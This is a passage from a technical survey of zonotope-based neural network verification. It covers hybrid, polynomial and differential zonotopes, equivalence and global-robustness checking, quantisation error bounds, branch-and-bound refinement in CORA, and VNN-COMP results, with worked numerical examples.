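| Representation of the same inputs | Continuous symbols | Binary symbols | Equations | Relaxation |
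|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the network | 83 | 20 | 71 | not given |
| After removing redundant parts | 21 | 5 | 14 | whole input square |
| First level of the technique | 1,118 | 5 | 504 | 3.2% larger than the smallest convex region |
| Full technique | 2,042 | 5 | 1,792 | smallest convex region |

The redundant parts had to be removed first. By Glunt and colleagues' formula, the full technique would have needed about 262 million continuous symbols for the original set with 20 binary symbols. Even the first level has more than 50 times as many symbols as the set it started from, and they give no run times, so it is unclear whether a solver would save time overall.

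### Convolutional networks

In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) give up some exactness to handle larger networks. They rewrite convolutions as ordinary affine layers, as AI2 does, and then reduce the number of symbols in two ways.

The method first removes neurons that barely affect the next layer. It multiplies the width of a neuron's output range by the sum of the neuron's absolute outgoing weights, and removes the neuron if the product is at most a chosen limit ρ. Suppose a neuron's output lies in [0.2, 0.5] and its two outgoing weights are 0.1 and −0.2. The product is 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09, so with ρ = 0.1 the method removes the neuron and adds the intervals [0.02, 0.05] and [−0.1, −0.04] to the biases of the next layer. This is sound, but it loses the information that the two intervals came from the same neuron.

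Second, they use the exact two-segment graph only for neurons whose range extends far enough on both sides of zero. For the others, they use the triangle, which needs no binary symbol. They compute the ranges with CROWN, because exact ranges would require solving two MILPs per neuron. With ρ = 0 and no triangles, the analysis is exact again.

They tested two MNIST networks on 1,000 random images. Every pixel at or above a brightness threshold could change to any value between 0 and 255δ, which darkens the bright parts of the digit. For comparison, they ran α-CROWN, which uses one relaxation for the whole region:

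| Network | Threshold, δ | Hybrid zonotope | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 245, 0.01 | 86.2% (0.51 s) | 86.2% (0.26 s) |
| Small | 230, 0.015 | 80.9% (0.71 s) | 80.9% (0.34 s) |
| Small | 200, 0.05 | 69.2% (1.75 s) | 67.9% (0.59 s) |
| Large | 245, 0.01 | 86.5% (0.81 s) | 86.5% (0.32 s) |
| Large | 230, 0.015 | 80.5% (1.42 s) | 80.4% (0.41 s) |
| Large | 200, 0.05 | 68.8% (3.60 s) | 66.7% (0.66 s) |

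The hybrid zonotope helped only with the larger changes, where it raised the share of images verified by up to 2.1 percentage points but took up to 5.5 times as long. Zhang and Xu did not compare it with β-CROWN, which also distinguishes the two cases of a ReLU.

Zhang and Xu also analysed a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons. Removing neurons left 3,295 when each pixel could change by 0.001, and 3,812 when it could change by 0.01. The savings were uneven, and at the larger change the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 neurons. Removing neurons and building the set took 3.19 seconds on average. They don't report how many images they verified, so this result shows only that they could build the set.

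### Recurrent networks in a control loop

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. Each layer computes its new state from its previous state and the current output of the layer before it. Both of these values depend on the same starting point, so an analysis that treats them as independent includes combinations that cannot occur.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study a loop in which one recurrent network models a machine and another controls it. The output of each step becomes the next input. They keep the two connected by stacking them in one hybrid zonotope with shared symbols and constraints. Only unstable neurons need binary symbols.

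To limit the size of the MILPs, the user sets a maximum number of binary symbols. The method then computes the area of the triangle, −lu/2, for every unstable neuron in all layers and time steps. The neurons with the largest areas keep their exact graphs, and the rest are relaxed to triangles. For example, a neuron with range [−1, 1] has a triangle of area 0.5, so it gets a binary symbol before one with range [−0.2, 1.8], whose triangle has area 0.18. Raising the limit never makes the final set larger.

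Zhang and Xu's main test modelled two carts connected by springs and dampers. The model network had 4 recurrent units and the controller had 8. The number of unstable ReLUs grew from 3 at the second time step to 9 at the fifth, so 9 binary symbols were enough for an exact result. With a limit of 2 binary symbols, the method gave larger sets that contained the exact ones. Nine binary symbols allow at most 512 combinations, so this example doesn't test whether the method works for larger networks. They give no run times.

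### Training against an unsafe set

Set-based training with ordinary zonotopes penalises a network for points in the enclosure that the network may never output. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) instead use the exact output set. They intersect it with a set of unsafe outputs and train the network until the intersection is empty.

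A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can check whether the set of unsafe outputs is empty, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how to adjust the network during training. Chung and Kousik let the input region grow or shrink by limiting its noise symbols to [−r, r] instead of [−1, 1], and look for the smallest r at which some output is unsafe. The network is safe on the original region if this value is above 1, and the loss is 1 minus this value.

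For example, take the network ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and suppose outputs of 0.8 or more are unsafe. The smallest r is 0.8, so the loss is 0.2. If training changes the network to 0.5 · ReLU(x), the input region must grow to r = 1.6 before an output becomes unsafe, so the loss is −0.6 and the network is safe.

The answer to a MILP often stays the same when the weights change slightly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik therefore relax the binary symbols and compute the gradient from a smoothed linear program. They solve the exact MILP every five training steps to check whether the network is safe.

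They tested this on networks with two inputs and two outputs, whose outputs initially overlapped an unsafe square. All eight networks became safe, including these:

| Hidden layers | Total time | Time per training step | Time per exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 neurons | 0.1 s | 0.03 s | 0.01 s |
| 120 neurons | 11.0 s | 1.2 s | 0.10 s |
| 240 neurons | 47.9 s | 11.9 s | 0.32 s |
| 3 layers of 80 neurons | 48.7 s | 11.8 s | 1.40 s |

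Their group's earlier method, based on constrained zonotopes, took 27 minutes for 20 neurons and ran out of time for 30. The new method spends most of its time computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices. Doubling the layer from 120 to 240 neurons made each training step about ten times slower.

The exact checks were surprisingly fast, given that 240 binary symbols have 2²⁴⁰ combinations. The small number of inputs may explain this. In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 240 lines divide a plane into at most 28,921 regions, so at most that many combinations can occur. The limit is much larger for a network that takes images as inputs.

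Chung and Kousik also trained a controller with three neurons to keep a simple moving system inside a non-convex region. Training took 625 steps and 12.6 seconds, but small changes to the training settings could make it fail. They also trained a driving policy with 20 neurons to slide a car into a parking space, and this training took 13.7 seconds. The policy's safety guarantee relies on a neural model of the car, whose error they estimated from samples, so it holds for the real car only if the samples captured the largest error.

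### Polynomial zonotopes

Polynomial zonotopes keep the continuous symbols and allow neurons to depend on their products and powers. Niklas Kochdumper and Matthias Althoff published a compact version in 2020. A point has the form

x = c + (a sum of generators times products of dependent symbols) + (a sum of generators times independent symbols).

A table of exponents records which product of symbols multiplies each generator. The independent symbols appear only on their own, as in an ordinary zonotope, and cover the remaining errors.

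Polynomial zonotopes make multiplication exact. For (1 + ε₁)(1 − ε₁), the simplest affine rule gave the range [0, 2], but a polynomial zonotope stores 1 − ε₁², which has the true range, [0, 1]. Polynomial zonotopes can also represent curved shapes, such as the piece of a parabola formed by the pair (ε₁, ε₁²). Any convex set that contains this curve also contains points off the curve.

For an activation function, a verifier can use a quadratic approximation instead of a straight line. On [−1, 1], the parabola 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625 never differs from ReLU(x) by more than 0.0625. If x = ε₁, this gives

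y = 0.0625 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₁² + 0.0625ε₂.

To store the pair (x, y), the verifier needs a centre and three generators:

| Part | Weight in x | Weight in y | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Dependent generator, exponent 1 | 1 | 0.5 | ε₁ |
| Dependent generator, exponent 2 | 0 | 0.5 | ε₁² |
| Independent generator | 0 | 0.0625 | ε₂ |

DeepZ's error term for the same neuron is 0.25, four times as large. The curved band around the graph has an area of 0.25, while the triangle has an area of 0.5 and DeepZ's parallelogram an area of 1.

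A tighter set doesn't guarantee tighter bounds, because the range of a polynomial is harder to compute. The true range of x − y is [−1, 0]. The polynomial form gives −0.0625 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₁² − 0.0625ε₂, whose exact range is [−1.125, 0.125]. A quick method might treat ε₁² as a separate unknown in [0, 1], which gives [−1.125, 0.5], wider than DeepZ's [−1, 0.5]. Splitting the range of ε₁ into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

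The number of terms also grows quickly. With 784 uncertain pixels, there are 307,720 different products of two symbols, counting squares. Each further quadratic layer can double the degree of the terms. A verifier has to limit this growth, for instance by moving small terms into independent generators, which loses their connection to the input.

### Proofs about analog circuits

Polynomial terms are a natural choice when the network's weights are themselves uncertain. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied analog networks, which compute with electric currents in a circuit. No two manufactured circuits are identical, so the weights vary from one to the next. Each layer therefore multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, which affine arithmetic can't do exactly.

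In the circuit studied by Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues, two transistor properties cause most of the variation. The researchers fitted polynomials of degree up to three to describe how each of the 64 possible weight values depends on these properties, and added a third unknown for the remaining variation. Both properties affect all the weights at once, and the polynomial zonotope represents each property by the same symbol everywhere, so it can track their combined effect through the network.

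They compared the analysis with 1,000 detailed circuit simulations per input:

| Network | Simulation time | Analysis time | Simulated outputs inside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data | 1.5 hours | 9.5 s | 99.1% |
| Iris flower data | 14 minutes | 1.2 s | 98.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 8.2 hours | 1.8 s | 97.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 23.4 hours | 3.4 s | 99.5% |

Fitting the polynomials took another 12 minutes, but each circuit design needs this only once. The sets don't contain all the simulated outputs because they cover only values of the two properties within three standard deviations of normal. The proofs therefore apply only to circuits within these limits, and only as far as the fitted polynomials describe the real circuit.

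Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues could also verify far fewer images as the limits on variation widened. Their convolutional network classified 93% of 100 test images correctly without variation. They could verify 81% for variations of up to one standard deviation, 64% for two and 28% for three. The networks were also tiny, and the fully connected MNIST network had ten hidden neurons and used images of 14 by 14 pixels. Larger circuits amplified the variations so much that the results were no longer useful.

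The correct label for one of the iris flowers could be proved with a polynomial zonotope but not with ordinary zonotopes. Using ordinary zonotopes meant replacing the polynomials with linear approximations, and the resulting set crossed the boundary between two classes.

### What each form makes exact

For ReLU inputs between −2 and 2, the quadratic approximation is 0.25z² + 0.5z + 0.125, with an error of at most 0.125. In the sum a + b, the products x₁x₂ cancel, leaving x₁ + 0.5x₁² + 0.5x₂² + 0.25, with an error of at most 0.25. The exact range of this expression, including the error, is [−0.5, 2.5]. This improves both of DeepZ's bounds. PyRAT's constraints improve only the lower bound, but they make it exact.

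| Form | What it represents exactly | Added per unstable ReLU | Expensive computation | Range of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zonotope | Affine layers | 1 symbol | Multiplying wide matrices | [−1, 3] |
| Constrained zonotope or star set | Also intersections and the triangle around one ReLU | 1 symbol, 2 inequalities | Ranges, by linear programming | [0, 3] |
| Polynomial zonotope | Affine layers, products and powers | 1 symbol and possibly many products | Ranges of polynomials, and storing their terms | [−0.5, 2.5] |
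| Hybrid zonotope with binary generators | Whole ReLU networks | 4 continuous symbols, 1 binary symbol, 3 equations | Almost any question about the set, by MILP | [0, 2] |

Only the hybrid zonotope removes the ReLU error completely, by leaving the choice between the two cases to the solver. Users can choose a compromise by setting Zhang and Xu's limit on binary symbols. A limit of zero approximates every unstable neuron with a triangle, and each additional binary symbol makes one more neuron exact.

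## Can zonotopes compare two networks or two inputs?

Engineers often shrink a network before they use it, by removing neurons or storing its weights with fewer bits, and they want to know how much this changes its outputs. To find out, a verifier compares the two networks on the same input. A verifier can also compare one network's outputs on two nearby inputs to check global robustness, which means checking whether a small change to the input can change the label anywhere in the input space, not just around one chosen image. Both tasks require bounding the difference between two runs. The verifier can compute one zonotope per run and subtract them, but the result is usually much too wide.

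### Why separate analyses give loose bounds

Take two identical copies of the neuron ReLU(x), both with the input x = ε₁. DeepZ's formula gives

first copy: 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂

second copy: 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃

Subtracting them cancels the ε₁ terms and leaves 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, whose range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The true difference is always 0. (Athavale and colleagues print [−1, 1] for such a neuron because their example uses an error term twice as large as DeepZ's.)

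If the two networks are identical, the verifier could use the same error symbol in both affine forms. This is unsound when the networks differ, because the same input can then cause different errors in the two ReLUs. With separate symbols, each pair of unstable ReLUs adds two errors that cannot cancel, however similar the networks are.

### A third zonotope for the difference

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) avoid this loss in *Revisiting Differential Verification* by tracking the difference directly. Their tool, VeryDiff, propagates an ordinary zonotope through each network. It also propagates a differential zonotope that encloses the difference between corresponding neurons. All three zonotopes share the input symbols. The differential zonotope starts at exactly 0 because both networks receive the same input.

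Let x and y be the vectors of activations in the two networks before an affine layer, with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂. The difference after the layer is

W₁x + b₁ − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The differential zonotope encloses x − y, and the second network's zonotope encloses y, so VeryDiff can compute the right-hand side without adding error. If the two networks have similar weights, W₁ − W₂ is small and adds little to the difference.

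The ReLU step is harder. VeryDiff distinguishes nine cases, according to whether each of the two neurons is always positive, always negative or unstable. For single neurons with inputs x and y, the difference between their outputs is:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 |
| Positive | Positive | x − y, unchanged |
| Positive or unstable | Negative | Output of the first neuron |
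| Negative | Positive or unstable | Minus the output of the second neuron |
| Unstable | Positive | (x − y) + ReLU(−x) |
| Positive | Unstable | (x − y) − ReLU(−y) |
| Unstable | Unstable | Somewhere between 0 and x − y |

Only the last three rows need a new symbol in the differential zonotope. The last row holds because a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. If the computed range of x − y is [l, u] with l < 0 < u, VeryDiff encloses the new difference by

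λ(x − y) − λl − μ + με_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ is half the larger of −l and u.

For example, suppose pruning turns ReLU(x) into ReLU(0.9x), with x = ε₁. The difference before the ReLU is 0.1ε₁, so l = −0.1, u = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. The difference after the ReLU is approximated by 0.05ε₁ + 0.05ε_new, which has the range [−0.1, 0.1]. The true range is [0, 0.1]. Subtracting two separate DeepZ forms gives a wider range of [−0.5, 0.55].

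If u is larger than −l, this formula widens the range to [−u, u]. For example, it widens [−0.2, 1] to [−1, 1], although the real difference cannot leave the original range. The extra width carries over into later layers.

### Which kinds of equivalence benefit

Teuber and colleagues tested two standard definitions of equivalence. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance ε (which is not a noise symbol here). They are Top-1 equivalent if they always predict the same label. To measure the effect of the differential zonotope, they ran VeryDiff with and without it, for up to two minutes per query:

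| Property | Networks compared with their originals | Queries | Proved with differential zonotope | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε equivalence | ACAS Xu, 5% to 30% of neurons removed | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| ε equivalence | MNIST, 5% of neurons removed | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| ε equivalence | MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| Top-1 equivalence | MNIST, 5% of neurons removed | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
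| Top-1 equivalence | MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

The differential zonotope helped a lot in verifying ε equivalence on MNIST, even after retraining had changed the remaining weights. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, VeryDiff did almost as well without it by splitting the input region into many small parts.

VeryDiff also proved ε equivalence more often than general verifiers, which handle the task by joining both networks into one large network that outputs the difference. The best of them, α,β-CROWN, proved 121 of the ACAS Xu queries and 175 of the MNIST queries with 5% of neurons removed. But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST (110 against VeryDiff's 62), and Teuber and colleagues ran it on a single processor thread, which may have slowed it down.

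For Top-1 equivalence, the differential zonotope added running time without helping the proof. Suppose it bounds the change in one label's lead over another between the two networks at 0.2. If the first network's lead is 1, the second network's lead is at least 0.8, so the label stays the same. But Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the first network's lead is 0, and there the second network's lead could be −0.2. Teuber and colleagues argue that this problem affects every method that bounds differences, whatever shapes it uses.

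They therefore propose a weaker property, which requires the same label only where the first network is confident. Confidence here means the softmax value of the predicted label, e^zᵢ/(e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ), where z₁, …, zₙ are the scores. If it is at least τ, then

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)) for every other label j.

For τ = 0.9, the predicted label's score exceeds every other score by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so a small difference between the networks cannot change the label. This condition is linear in the scores, so a linear program can use it. The condition is exact for two labels, but for five it also admits outputs with confidence as low as 0.69, which can cause false alarms.

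The main test used small networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Teuber and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the neurons, retrained the networks briefly and posed 1,600 queries with various confidence thresholds and input regions. VeryDiff found real disagreements in 1,427 queries, so the pruned networks often contradicted the originals even where the originals were confident. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 of the remaining queries, and α,β-CROWN did so in 18.

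Most of that lead over α,β-CROWN did not come from the differential zonotope, since VeryDiff proved 73 cases without it. The differential zonotope mainly saved time, with speedups of up to 677 times at a threshold of 0.99, but the benefit shrank as the threshold approached 1. The gain was clearer for rice-grain classifiers that had been pruned but not retrained, with 236 proofs against 200. The speedups there were largest when the weights had changed little, and smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

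### Global robustness

Local robustness says nothing about inputs far from the chosen image. Extending it to all pairs of nearby inputs fails for any network that uses more than one label, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based global robustness avoids this by ignoring uncertain predictions. Athavale and colleagues study two versions, for a distance d and a confidence threshold τ:

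- Asymmetric: if the confidence at x is above τ, every input within d of x receives the same label as x.
- Symmetric: if two inputs are within d of each other and the confidence is above τ at both, they receive the same label.

The symmetric version, which they introduce, is weaker. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input x gives its two labels the scores x and 0. Its confidence reaches 0.75 only if x is at least ln 3 (about 1.1) or at most −ln 3. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least 2.19 apart, so the symmetric version holds for d = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. The asymmetric version fails because the classifier is confident at x = 1.1 but gives a different label at x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away. Someone who sends all uncertain predictions to a human reviewer may only need the symmetric version.

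### How to represent a pair of nearby inputs

TwoSafe reuses VeryDiff's propagation with the same network on both sides. W₁ − W₂ is then 0, so an affine layer multiplies the difference by the weights. But the difference no longer starts at 0, and the initial affine forms must describe exactly the pairs (x, y) that are close enough.

Take one input between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1. Athavale and colleagues show that several obvious choices go wrong:

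- Using x = y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and a separate difference of 0.1ε₂ is unsound. The two forms are always equal, so the analysis leaves out pairs such as x = 0 and y = 0.1.
- Using x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ is sound, but their difference ranges over [−1, 1]. Representing the difference by 0.1ε₃ instead gives the right range but loses its connection to x and y.
- Using y = x + 0.1ε₂ lets y range over [−0.1, 1.1], which includes invalid inputs. Shrinking the weight of ε₁ to 0.4 fixes this but restricts x to [0.1, 0.9].

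The solution is to give both inputs a common symbol and a small private one each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃

x − y = 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃

Both inputs now range over [0, 1] and their difference over [−0.1, 0.1]. Athavale and colleagues proved with the proof assistant Isabelle that the forms describe every allowed pair and no others. In general, for inputs between c − r and c + r that differ by at most d, the common symbol has weight r − d/2 and each private symbol has weight d/2. The researchers call the result a differential halo zonotope, because the private symbols add a small halo around each point the common symbol reaches.

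Their two-input network, which outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the benefit. If each input lies in [0, 1] and may change by up to 0.1, the output can really change by at most 0.2. The first ReLU is stable. The second is unstable in both runs, and its input changes by at most 0.2, so VeryDiff's formula halves that change and adds an error of 0.1. With D₁ and D₂ for the changes in the two inputs, the change in the output is

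(D₁ + D₂) + 0.5(D₁ − D₂) + 0.1ε_new = 1.5D₁ + 0.5D₂ + 0.1ε_new,

which lies in [−0.3, 0.3]. Subtracting separate DeepZ forms would replace the last term with two errors of 0.25 each and give [−0.7, 0.7].

TwoSafe then uses linear programs to check, for every two labels, whether both could win with enough confidence in the final zonotopes. If the result is inconclusive, it divides the problem by splitting the range of a noise symbol. Splitting ε₁ at 0 gives parts in which the inputs range over [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and the overlap ensures that no pair is missed. Splitting the input range itself at 0.5 would be unsound, because the pair 0.48 and 0.52 would belong to neither half.

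### What TwoSafe proved

The earlier method for this property had only handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on an LHC network with two layers of 40 ReLUs, an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50, and a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities (HAR) from 561 sensor values. The table gives the time TwoSafe took for a selection of settings, with a limit of two hours:

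| Network | Distance | Confidence above | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
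| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

The earlier method proved none of these properties. It ran out of memory on the HAR network, and on the other two it either timed out or reported false counterexamples. Part of the reason is its approximation of softmax, which can be off by 0.40 for a network with five labels.

Depth seems to be a greater obstacle than width or the number of inputs. TwoSafe proved every HAR property that it could prove without splitting, while the symmetric property on ACAS Xu took 168,798 splits at a threshold of 0.6. The HAR network also had the advantage of being trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make networks easier to verify.

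The counterexample for HAR is a pair of inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in each sensor value but receive different labels, both with confidence above 0.6. It also refutes the asymmetric property, although TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking that property directly.

The ACAS Xu results may be weaker than they seem, because a network that never reaches the confidence threshold satisfies both properties trivially. TwoSafe runs each network at the centres of its zonotopes to search for a confident input, and it found one for every network except ACAS Xu. The input region is also small for a global property, since three of the five inputs vary by at most 0.08 while the other two range from −0.5 to 0.5.

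### Bounding the error from quantisation

Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes to bound how far a quantised network's outputs can be from those of the original. Their rule for the quantised activation function, described earlier, covers both the rounding and the clamping to a fixed range with a single new noise symbol. For an input between −2 and 3 and a clamping limit well above 3, it gives

y = 0.667x + 0.5 + 0.833ε_new.

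If one approximated the rounding first and then applied DeepZ's formula to remove negative values, the two error terms would add up to 1.02 instead of 0.833.

Unlike VeryDiff, the method of Debbas and colleagues propagates a zonotope through each network separately and subtracts only the final zonotopes. It gives each network its own input symbols, because the quantised network receives a rounded version of the input. The final zonotopes therefore have no symbols in common, so nothing cancels, and the bounds are the same as those from subtracting one output interval from the other. Debbas and colleagues also tried sharing the input symbols, but the average width of the bounds barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. This suggests that most of the width comes from errors that the activation functions introduce.

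They tested both ordinary zonotopes and constrained ones, in which each unstable neuron adds two inequalities. The rival method was the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, which bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks, each quantised to 6, 8 and 10 bits, with five region sizes around a single input. The table shows the average width of the error bounds, where smaller is better:

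| Radius | Ordinary zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif (symbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6/256 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13/256 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19/256 | 512.2 (1 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

Constrained zonotopes gave bounds 36% to 39% narrower than ordinary zonotopes at every radius but took roughly 100 to 500 times as long. Adding one or two more inequalities per neuron made almost no further difference. At the two smallest radii, even ordinary zonotopes gave tighter bounds than QEBVerif, and they took about 1 ms, compared with more than 400 ms for QEBVerif. At radii of 13/256 and above, QEBVerif gave tighter bounds than both kinds of zonotope. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's slower second stage,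 which refines the bounds with mixed-integer programming.

At small radii, the zonotopes outperform QEBVerif mainly when quantisation is coarse. At a radius of 6/256 with 6 bits, the constrained bounds had a width of 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly tighter, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

At a radius of 19/256, changing the number of bits changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, while QEBVerif's bounds tightened with more bits. More bits should make the quantised network more accurate, so the zonotope bounds at this radius mostly reflect the looseness of the two separate analyses and depend little on quantisation. A differential zonotope could reduce this looseness, but Debbas and colleagues did not test one.

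## How do zonotope verifiers perform today, and what do their certificates guarantee?

A single zonotope pass often ends without a proof, whether it analyses one network or compares two. Practical verifiers therefore use it as one step in a search called branch and bound. They divide an undecided problem into smaller ones, propagate a new zonotope for each, and test concrete inputs along the way. For ReLU networks, this search can in principle always reach a decision, but the number of subproblems may grow exponentially.

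### Splitting inputs and neurons

The earlier example network computes a + b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. If outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, the network is safe because its true maximum is 2, but DeepZ's upper bound is 3.

A verifier can split the input region at x₁ = 0. The new upper bounds are 1.33 for negative x₁ and 2.67 for positive x₁, so only the positive half is still undecided. Splitting that half at x₁ = 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof after five passes. The bounds improve because smaller regions lead to smaller ReLU errors.

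The verifier can also split a neuron's range at zero. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the first ReLU changes nothing, but the upper bound is still 3, so it splits the second neuron as well. Both remaining cases are affine and have a maximum of 2. Splitting also takes five passes, but it gives the exact bound.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ regions. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks. It can choose which input to split with a heuristic called ReCIPH, which is based on the size of the coefficients in the linear approximation.

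CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, can split inputs and neurons at the same time. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) choose the splits by computing how strongly each one affects the F-radius of the output zonotope, a measure of size they had also used in training. The usual alternative is the network's own gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is but not whether a split would tighten the enclosure.

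### Using the output zonotope to discard inputs

Koller and colleagues also found a way to avoid many splits. The input and output zonotopes share noise symbols, so a condition on the output implies a condition on the input. In the example, DeepZ's affine form is

a + b = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, with x₁ = ε₁.

The two error symbols can add at most 1, so the output can reach 2.5 only if ε₁ is at least 0.5. Every unsafe input therefore has x₁ ≥ 0.5, and CORA can discard the other three quarters of the input region without splitting it. A second pass over the remaining quarter gives an upper bound of 2.4, which proves the property after two passes instead of five.

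In general, let the output zonotope be c + Gε + Eη, where ε contains the input symbols and η the error symbols. Suppose an output y is unsafe if t · y ≥ s. Every unsafe input must then satisfy

tGε ≥ s − t · c − ‖tE‖₁,

where ‖tE‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of tE. This is a linear constraint on the input symbols, so the remaining inputs form a constrained zonotope. CORA tightens the region with matrix operations alone, so it needs no linear-program solver and can process many subproblems at once on a GPU. It repeats the refinement eight times after each split.

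The second zonotope in the example has the range [0.8, 2.4], although the network can output 0. Refinement keeps only the inputs that might be unsafe, so the later zonotopes no longer enclose all the outputs. This is enough to prove the property, but the final range is not a valid general bound on the network's output.

CORA also uses the shared symbols to search for a counterexample. It finds the point of the output zonotope that lies furthest in the unsafe direction, reads off the values of its input symbols and runs the network on the corresponding input. Suppose outputs above 1.8 were unsafe in the example. The highest point has ε₁ = 1, and ε₂ can be 0 because it doesn't appear in the output. The network outputs 2 at (1, 0), so that input is a real counterexample. The search can fail when the highest point relies on error values that never occur, and CORA then continues splitting.

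Koller and colleagues measured the effect of refinement on ACAS Xu and on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

| Measure | ACAS Xu, without refinement | ACAS Xu, with | safeNLP, without | safeNLP, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest run | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
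| Instances solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Refinement made each round of the search slower, up to 303 milliseconds instead of 119 on ACAS Xu, but total time still fell because there were fewer subproblems. In the first 50 rounds on safeNLP, the counterexample search found counterexamples for 647 of 1,080 instances, while the fast gradient sign method found them for 257.

They then compared CORA with the results of other tools from the 2024 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The percentages are instances solved, either by a proof or by a counterexample:

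| Tool | ACAS Xu | safeNLP | Image classifiers (CORA benchmark) | Indoor camera images (MetaRoom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 99.5% | 89.2% | 81.1% | 97.0% |
| PyRAT | 98.9% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 97.0% |
| nnenum | 99.5% | 89.2% | 14.4% | 46.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% | 87.8% | 98.0% |

CORA ran on a laptop, while the other tools had run on more powerful competition servers. However, the 2024 instances were already public when Koller and colleagues tested CORA. The competitions of 2025 and 2026 compared the tools under common rules.

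### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The VNN-COMP organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned CROWN bounds with branch and bound, won both years. For 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list PyRAT in third place, CORA in fourth, NNV in fifth and nnenum in sixth, out of seven tools. Second place went to NeuralSAT, which combines bounds on neurons with the clause-learning search of logic solvers. Under an alternative scoring scheme, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places.

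The 2026 results, presented in Lisbon in July, cover 13 tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these figures for the main track, which had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances:
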